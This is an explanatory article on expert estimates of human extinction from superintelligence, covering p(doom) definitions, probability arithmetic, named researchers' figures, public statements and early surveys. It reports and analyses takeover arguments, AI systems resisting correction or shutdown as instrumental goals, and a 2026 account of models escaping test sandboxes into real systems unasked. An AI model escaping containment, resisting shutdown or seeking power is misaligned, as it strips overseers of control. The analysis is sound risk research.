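# Expert opinion on human extinction from artificial superintelligence

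## What the claim says and what the numbers mean

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Some prominent AI researchers say it could kill every human being, perhaps within about 30 years, and many of them estimate the probability. Other AI researchers think the danger is remote or the question is badly posed. Researchers have polled computer scientists on versions of this question since the early 1970s, and people who quote the polls today often reduce them to one figure, such as "10 percent". Such a figure means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to, by what date, and on what assumptions.

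### The machines and the outcomes

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. It defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ...". Under this definition, a program that beats everyone at chess, or at proving theorems, does not qualify if it is mediocre at persuading people or running a company.

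Surveys mostly ask about a nearer milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is their term for human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom wanted a new term because existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", would have tied their questionnaire to particular camps. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. They later admitted that "most" was vague, because it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions most people work in. The large surveys since 2016 set a higher bar, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two forecasts for HLMI can therefore be about rather different machines, and neither has to be a superintelligence.

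*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, the death of all humans, from two other permanent losses. In an irreversible collapse of civilization, some people may survive but can never rebuild. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably, but they have lost any real influence over the direction of civilization and any realistic way of regaining it. This could happen without a disaster if people gradually handed over decisions to AI systems until nobody could reclaim them.

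The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so extinction is only one form of it. Catastrophic risk, in careful usage, is smaller. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the term for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allows recovery. Writers often use these terms loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and it proposes keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Ord's broader sense is still common, and many survey questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so a percentage for existential catastrophe should not be read as the probability of extinction.

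P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include a loss of control over society. King (2024) lists further ambiguities about dates and conditions in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. The term can refer to the probability of death from AI within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after superintelligence is built, assuming someone builds it.

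Two researchers who both put their p(doom) at 20 percent may have different outcomes in mind. One may see a one-in-five chance that AI kills everybody before 2050. The other may expect no killing, but see a one-in-five chance that AI systems gradually take over the running of the world over the next century or two while people live pleasantly under them. Barnard describes a similar pair in *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, and adds that their two scenarios plausibly call for different preventive measures. People who give different numbers can also largely agree. A commenter on King's essay imagines Alice, who says 90 percent, and Bob, who says 5. Both consider disempowerment very likely and neither much fears that AI will kill everyone, but Alice counts disempowerment as "doom" and Bob takes the word to mean death.

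A p(doom) is a degree of belief. Insurers can calculate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but there is no record of past superintelligences to count. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### The argument, and where sceptics get off

The reasoning behind the warnings does not depend on the details of any present system. AI may come to exceed humans at planning, science and persuasion, and may do so quickly if AI systems can design their own successors. Its goals may differ from ours, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring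 resources and keeping the final goal from being changed, help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system with these intermediate goals has a reason to resist when people try to correct it or switch it off, even if it does not hate them. If it is far more capable than they are, they may be unable to stop it.

Some writers compare our position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are cleverer, not stronger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never ruled them, and chimpanzees didn't shape humans, whereas people build AI systems and can steer much of the process. The comparison also suggests only that humans could lose control, not that they would go extinct. In *AI Research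 Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) go further, arguing that people could not survive in most of the states the Earth could be in, so a system powerful enough to remake the planet could well kill everyone as a side effect unless its makers had taken great care to make it safe. They call this the human fragility argument.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Some sceptics reject the first because they doubt that machines will outperform people in every area, or at least that they will do so soon. More of the disagreement is about the second, which combines several claims.

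One of those claims is that a highly intelligent system could have goals that are bad for us. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing. Carlsmith argues against the general idea that intelligence brings good values with it, using the example of a machine built to lose at chess, which will not come to see that it ought to try to win as it gets smarter. That seems right, but it shows only that a clever machine could have bad goals, not that the machines people actually train will have them.

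The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the warnings of extinction are incoherent. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning, they describe a machine powerful enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. The usual reply is the story of Midas, whose wish was granted in full and harmed him because he had wished for the wrong thing. A capable machine could likewise do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Andreessen's other objection, that nobody can test the claim, is harder to answer. Researchers can test whether existing AI systems resist correction, but the last steps of the argument concern machines that do not exist.

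Other sceptics grant that some AI systems will seek power but doubt that they would succeed. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, finds it plausible that people would contain a series of worsening failures and respond with recalls, laws and treaties, much as several countries cut back nuclear power after its accidents. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing for extinction also has to explain why rescue, adaptation and plain survival would fail everywhere. A person can therefore consistently think disempowerment likely and extinction unlikely.

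### Arrival and outcome

Since the argument has stages, its probability has stages too. For any chosen date,

P(catastrophe by the date) = P(superintelligence by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given superintelligence by then).

The second factor is a conditional probability, the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within the same period. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 percent. A colleague who gives arrival a 10 percent chance, and catastrophe after arrival a 50 percent chance, also reaches 5 percent, but for different reasons. If both learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive within that time, her estimate would rise to about 10 percent and his to about 50 percent.

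The product above understates the total risk from AI because it leaves out catastrophes that don't require superintelligence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could figure in the death of all or almost all humans, and sorts the deliberate ones by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, for example, may not need superintelligence. A full account would add a second term for catastrophes of that kind.

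Some writers cut the chain more finely. Carlsmith uses six premises, all with a deadline of 2070 and each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks conferring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would gain them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive.
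4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities and got about 5 percent in 2021, which he raised to more than 10 percent a year later. This is his estimate of the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking machines before 2070, and it does not measure the chance of extinction or cover every danger from AI. He notes that the estimate would be higher with a later deadline, or on the assumption that people do build the advanced systems. The result is also sensitive to small changes in each probability. Six steps at 0.6 apiece come to just under 5 percent, while six at 0.8 come to 26 percent, and few people can say whether their confidence in such a step is nearer 0.6 or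 0.8. *We made a map of the Doom Debate* (2026), from a project led by Sean Herrington, instead divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios and gives each one a likelihood and a chance of doom if it happens. Multiplying these two numbers for each scenario and adding the results gives the overall chance of doom.

Surveys often ask only for the conditional part, with no date. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked about its effect on humanity "in the long run". Converting an answer to such a question into a risk within 30 years requires two more estimates: the chance that HLMI arrives within that time, and the share of the danger that falls before the deadline. If someone answers 10 percent for catastrophe and puts each of these at one half, her risk within 30 years is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent. Someone else who also answers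 10 percent, but expects HLMI in the twenty-third century, would put the 30-year risk close to zero.

In that calculation, HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Many worried researchers think an early arrival would be more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare, and they would need a number higher than 0.1 in the middle. The undated answer is still an upper limit on the 30-year risk, because a person with consistent beliefs cannot think a catastrophe caused by HLMI within 30 years is more probable than one at any time, given HLMI. That answer is not enough to work out how far below the limit the 30-year risk lies.

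The same mistake happens in ordinary argument. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong discussion, predicts that one person will estimate how likely doom is if people build superintelligence soon and with present techniques, and someone else will repeat that estimate as a forecast of what will happen.

### Averages, and the people who do not answer

Most reports of a survey with hundreds of answers give only one or two figures. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 20 percent. If the last person changes 82 to 42, the mean drops to 12 percent and the median stays at 5 percent. When most answers are low, there is far more room for outliers above them than below, which pulls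 the mean up. The same happens with dates. Müller and Bostrom explain that respondents could not give a past year for the arrival of HLMI but could give any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean much later than the median.

Neither figure is the correct one. A median of 5 percent describes the typical respondent but doesn't show the alarmed one, and "experts say 20 percent" is an odd description of five people of whom four said 10 or less. Multiplying a survey's median probability of arrival by its median probability of catastrophe given arrival can also mislead. For example, three people might put these two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.02, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.1. The medians are 0.5 and 0.1, which multiply to 5 percent. But the risks implied by each person's own answers are 1.8, 25 and 1 percent, with a median of 1.8 percent.

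Averaging survey answers does not correct for non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who ignore a survey hold different views from those who fill it in. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction. If 60 of them reply and only 90 of the other 900 do, 40 percent of the replies come from worried people, four times their true share. Inviting ten times as many researchers would not change that percentage if they replied at the same rates. A low response rate does not prove that the results are biased, since busy people may skip a survey for reasons unrelated to their views. Bias is more likely when the topic or the sender's name gives one camp more reason to reply. Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire under their own names to some people who had attended conferences they organised and to some researchers who had probably never heard of them, and they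 attribute the uneven response rates to that difference.

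## Public warnings of extinction and the experts who reject them

### Geoffrey Hinton's estimates

The best-known figure comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He had earlier put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. Asked on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 whether he had changed his mind, he said 10 to 20 percent. Newspapers reported this as the probability of human extinction within 30 years, and *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) repeats that version.

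Hinton has given similar probabilities for events other than extinction. In an April 2025 television interview quoted by Fortune, he put the chance that AI systems "take over" at 10 to 20 percent. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a conversation in which he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. Takeover and extinction can have the same probability if he thinks that machines in control would almost certainly kill everyone. Otherwise, takeover should have the higher probability, because it includes futures in which people survive.

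In the April 2025 interview, Hinton said the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99, and that nearly all experts could agree on that much. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that some people put the danger below 1 percent. His friend Yann LeCun expects humans always to stay in control, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is sure that superintelligence would wipe them out. Hinton finds both positions extreme and places himself somewhere in between, without knowing where. In 2024 he said that his own impression, before he allowed for the views of colleagues, was above 50 percent. His published range is therefore partly a compromise with other people's opinions, and adding him to a list of independent experts counts some of those opinions twice. In August 2026 he made his "wild guess" remark on CNN, adding,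 as Scribner reports, that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Hinton's reasons for worry are firmer than his numerical estimate. He has compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who had better be sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his view that even without a malicious user, an AI system may derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people". Hinton said that present systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal someone gives them, rather than about human well-being.

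In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent seemed a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction, although nobody knew how to calculate it. He thought an estimate of 1 percent would be silly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), also reports that he used to think catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less. His estimate of "10 to 20 percent within 30 years" dates from 2024 and no longer reflects his view.

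A month later Hinton said that he was not predicting anything specific. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. This is a good point about what people should do at a given level of risk, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is 10 percent.

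### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every human will die. They present this as nearly certain but do not claim to know when it would happen.

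Yudkowsky and Soares start from how AI systems are made. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as growing a mind rather than crafting one. The system may therefore end up with goals that differ from what its training rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with a similarly odd goal would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and would have reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. They do not claim to know how it would win, but they expect that it would, just as an amateur playing a chess champion can expect to lose without foreseeing the moves.

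They add that humanity would get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but this failure would kill the people who could learn from it. Methods that work on a system too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to do so.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI system able to solve that problem would already be too dangerous to trust. But if there is a stage in which AI systems are good enough to do the research and still too weak to get away with sabotaging it, the jump from harmless systems to lethal ones need not happen in a single step, and near certainty of extinction looks too strong. The sweetener example also does not settle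 how odd a machine's goals would be, or whether every odd goal would be fatal.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, not a forecast that everyone will die. Someone could accept all of it and still consider the overall risk of extinction low because she expects governments to forbid attempts to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do so through an enforced worldwide halt.

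### What the signers of joint statements endorsed

Thousands of people have signed public statements about these dangers, and writers often cite the signatures as if each one were an estimate of the risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

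Signers agreed that the risk is real enough to deserve serious effort, but not on its size, its timing, how it might come about or what to do about it. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign sincerely. Among eight billion people, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 million lives, which many would call a global priority.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed this call too. It goes much further as policy than the 2023 sentence but says less about extinction. Its preamble lists extinction as one fear among several,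 along with economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control, so a signer may care mainly about jobs. Members of the public could also sign, and early signers included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, so the number of signatures does not measure expert opinion.

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition of 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models, according to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026). Nolan reports more than 1,300 signers by September and describes the request as one for tools to slow automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. The signers have seen more of the technology than most people, and many of them would lose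 money from a slowdown. But they could support the petition without worrying about extinction, for example because they fear cyberattacks.

In October 2026, Constantin reports, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for something narrower, a global organisation that would write rules for containing models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures. In a 2023 interview quoted in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, the ethicist Abhishek Gupta complained that such letters "primarily serve as virtue signaling without any tangible action". His complaint is a fair description of the 2023 sentence, which asked nobody to do anything in particular, but it describes the later ones poorly.

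### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, and he said this could happen before the end of the decade. His posts had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

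Coxon was describing what his colleagues believed could happen, and gave no probability. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. Coxon said researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

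Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate of the probability was above 10 percent within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His estimate is clearer than most because it specifies extinction rather than disempowerment and gives a deadline. Within days, 凤凰网 had misattributed the 10 percent figure to Coxon.

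Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. He added that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. Zeteo collected statements from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, Hubinger, and current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The nine chose to speak up, in reply to a post that most of them agreed with, so their statements don't show what share of the companies' staff holds this belief. They do show that it is common enough there for people to voice it under their own names.

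Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes a statement in which he wrote that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if people build it before alignment methods become more robust. He added that "most people could die" in that case, but gave no probability for these deaths. In April 2023, he published separate estimates for different outcomes, so accurate quotations of him can give different figures. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. For the ten years after powerful AI is built, he gave a 20 percent probability that most humans die and a 46 percent probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future. He warned readers that his numbers shifted from day to day.

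Politicians reacted within days. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning. The computer scientist Cal Newport took Hubinger at his word and, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found his post more shocking than the resignation. The newsletter Interconnects praised Hubinger for at least being clear about what he meant, but called estimates of the chance of annihilation useless.

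Others suspected that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering in June, and Nolan reports that its valuation could approach 2 trillion dollars. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presents the critics' argument that talk of doom raises AI companies' value by making their products sound powerful, and that it invites regulation that would favour the firms already leading the industry. Coxon had expected this accusation and denied it in his posts. He also said he was leaving the industry, which makes a marketing motive seem less likely.

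The history of the belief is better evidence against the charge. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traces it to the mid-2000s, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A company may still find a sincere belief useful, but the commercial effect is unclear, and AFP's *AI doomsday warnings unlikely to slow IPOs but questions linger* (2026) expected it to be small. Anthropic's IPO filing, published in October, listed existential risk among the dangers of advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (2026). This is weak evidence either way, because US rules require companies going public to disclose their risks, and a long list helps protect them from lawsuits. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that Amodei has given Anthropic's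 new investors fair warning.

People who reject the warnings can have commercial interests too. Huang, whose company sells the chips on which most of these systems run, called the extinction warnings irresponsible and unscientific in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. A few days later, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quoted him calling such predictions "hurtful". A speaker's motives can make people trust him less, but neither Huang's commercial interest nor Hubinger's sincerity shows which of them is right.

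### Comparing estimates with different deadlines

The best-known estimates rarely describe the same event over the same period.

| Person | Date | Event | Probability | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | Extinction | 10–20% | 30 years |
| Hinton | April 2025 | AI takes control | 10–20% | None stated |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction | About 10% | Perhaps ten years or less |
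| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% | Ten years |
| Christiano | April 2023 | Death of most humans | 20% | Ten years from the building of powerful AI |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Near certainty | None stated |
| LeCun | 2026 | "Doom" | Far lower than nuclear holocaust | None stated |

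Scribner adds Elon Musk, at about 20 percent, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99 percent. Most of these figures cannot be compared without asking the people who gave them what they meant. Hubinger's figure and Hinton's 2024 figure can be compared, since both are for extinction, each with a deadline.

Hubinger puts the risk at just over 10 percent over ten years, while Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 percent over 30. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger is clearly the more worried of the two. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one decade, its chance of surviving three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the risk over 30 years is about 27 percent, well above Hinton's range. Hinton's range is equivalent to roughly 3.5 to 7 percent over ten years.

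The assumption of a constant yearly risk works for house fires, where next year will be much like this one, but it works poorly for superintelligence. Because the danger comes from a system that does not yet exist, the yearly risk should be close to zero at first and rise sharply around the system's arrival. After that it may fall again, either because people have learned to control such systems or because the systems turned out to be harmless. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and that its arrival will quickly settle whether humanity survives, can consistently put the risk of extinction at 10 percent over both the next ten years and the next thirty. Someone who expects it in 15 years could consistently say 1 percent over ten years and 20 percent over thirty.

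Uncertainty about the danger also makes the conversion less reliable. Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two theories, one that AI carries no risk of extinction and one that it carries a 20 percent risk in every decade. Her ten-year risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as before. Over 30 years it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 24 percent instead of 27, because every decade that people survive makes the no-risk theory more likely. If she instead gives 90 percent odds to no risk and 10 percent to certain extinction within the decade, her 30-year risk stays at 10 percent.

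Without the assumption, a ten-year estimate gives only a minimum for the 30-year risk, which cannot be lower than the risk over the first ten years. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a 30-year risk of more than 10 percent. He may have agreed entirely with Hinton's 2024 view, or he may have been far more pessimistic.

### Experts who expect no extinction

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

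He has long argued that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, so a clever machine would have no such wish unless somebody built it in. In a 2019 exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he responded to the objection that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. He said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful system an open-ended goal without adding safeguards. He expects people to make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, through long and patient improvement. He also doubts that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can reach human-level intelligence. He thinks this will take a different design, one that plans its actions to satisfy explicit objectives and can have limits on its behaviour built in.

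Much of the reassurance therefore concerns machines that most companies are not yet building. LeCun's argument about built-in safeguards does not apply if superintelligence comes from the present approach, in which training shapes a system's goals indirectly. He thinks it won't come from that approach, and he may be right, but what Axios calls "breathtaking leaps in autonomy" and in hacking over the past year have cast doubt on that forecast.

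The two sides interpret the hacking incidents of summer 2026 differently. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems, and that both companies paused some of their tests. In an interview described by Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun attributed the escapes to leaky sandboxes, or badly sealed test environments. Marks stressed that nobody had asked the models to do it. These explanations are compatible, because a better sandbox would have stopped the escapes, but a leak explains only how a model got out, not why it did. How worrying that is depends on whether people can keep building sandboxes that contain the models as they improve.

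Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, set out her objections in a 2019 newspaper essay and a 2023 public debate in Toronto, where she and LeCun opposed Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. She doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can increase without changing anything else. In people, it is closely tied to common sense, social life and an understanding of what others mean. She finds it implausible that a machine would plan with superhuman skill yet misread a simple request, as the usual extinction scenario assumes. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as spreading bias and false information.

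Mitchell's argument works well against the crude story of a machine that takes an order too literally, but less well against Hinton's version, in which the machine may understand perfectly what people want and give it too little weight. To answer Hinton, Mitchell would have to argue that understanding what people want brings some concern for them, a claim Carlsmith disputes.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, firms have to turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and governments then have to rearrange their work around it, which takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends on power, meaning the ability to affect the world, and that people can withhold power from a system however intelligent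 it is. They argue that a company would not give an AI system important decisions until it had proved itself on less important ones, and that a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail those early trials.

They also reject the idea that safety depends on giving AI the right goals, because ordinary engineering offers other protections, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a program may access. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its probability is above zero. This is more cautious than LeCun's "zero concerns". They have separately argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

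Slow adoption is a strong argument against scenarios in which people gradually hand power to machines. It is a weaker argument against scenarios in which a system takes access nobody gave it, because the models that escaped in 2026 did so during testing, before any customer had adopted them. But those failures were visible and killed nobody, and the companies responded by adding monitoring and safeguards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a normal technology to go wrong. People who worry about extinction reply that a far more capable system might not fail so visibly the first time.

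Some commentators accept the danger but think it gets too much attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) acknowledges that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. This is a view about priorities, and someone can hold it with almost any estimate of the probability of extinction that isn't high.

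In October 2025, Snoswell and four other Australian experts answered the yes-or-no question in their title, and three of the five said no. The five came from Queensland University of Technology, the Australian Catholic University, the national science agency CSIRO, Torrens University and the University of Melbourne, and their fields ranged from computational intelligence to digital ethics. Five people are too few for the split to mean much, and yes-or-no answers don't show how far apart they were. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 2 percent could answer differently if one considers that a serious threat and the other considers it too small to worry about.

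## The poll in Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that machines much cleverer than people could bring about an existential catastrophe. Early in the book he spends four pages on what experts expect, drawing mainly on a poll he and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. The poll had one question about catastrophe, with no mention of extinction and no date, yet people often cite it for the claim that AI researchers fear extinction within a generation. The average answer to that question was four times higher in one group of experts than in another.

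### Polls before 2012

The oldest poll that Müller and Bostrom discuss dates from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. Hardly anyone expected this within ten years, and the others were split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and longer. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, most of the rest thought it was substantial, and a few thought it was overwhelming. Nobody knows what percentage they meant by "substantial", but computer scientists clearly disagreed about the danger some forty years before Bostrom's book.

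In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field of artificial intelligence. The organisers polled the audience with wireless voting devices. In one question, they asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The audience included many prominent researchers and a number of graduate students, and the counts do not separate the two groups.

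Polls at meetings on human-level AI produced earlier dates. In 2009 Seth Baum and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The typical respondent saw an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a person in conversation.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a response rate of about 41 percent. The median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050. Their form was the model for the later poll and asked for the same three dates and offered the same five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Respondents put more of their probability on the two extremes than on the middle. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the pattern was not due to a split between optimists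 and pessimists. Sandberg and Bostrom described the exercise as informal polling of "an already self-selected group" and advised treating the results with considerable caution.

### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger sample that did not come from a single meeting. They approached four groups by email, with two reminders.

| Group | Members | Invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
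| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek association for AI | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Total | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Müller organised the PT-AI conference. He and Bostrom organised the Oxford meeting on the impacts and risks of general AI and hosted the other Oxford meeting. Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists, often critical of large claims about easy progress. Most AGI participants do technical work, but they want the field to return to its original goal of general intelligence, which most researchers had set aside for narrower problems. The Greek association admits only published researchers.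 The TOP100 are senior, older than the average academic, and often American.

The two conference groups made up 36 percent of the people invited but sent 68 percent of the replies. Any overall average from the poll therefore mostly reflects the views of people who had gone to a conference about the nature or future of thinking machines. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies once in each, so the 170 replies may come from fewer than 170 people.

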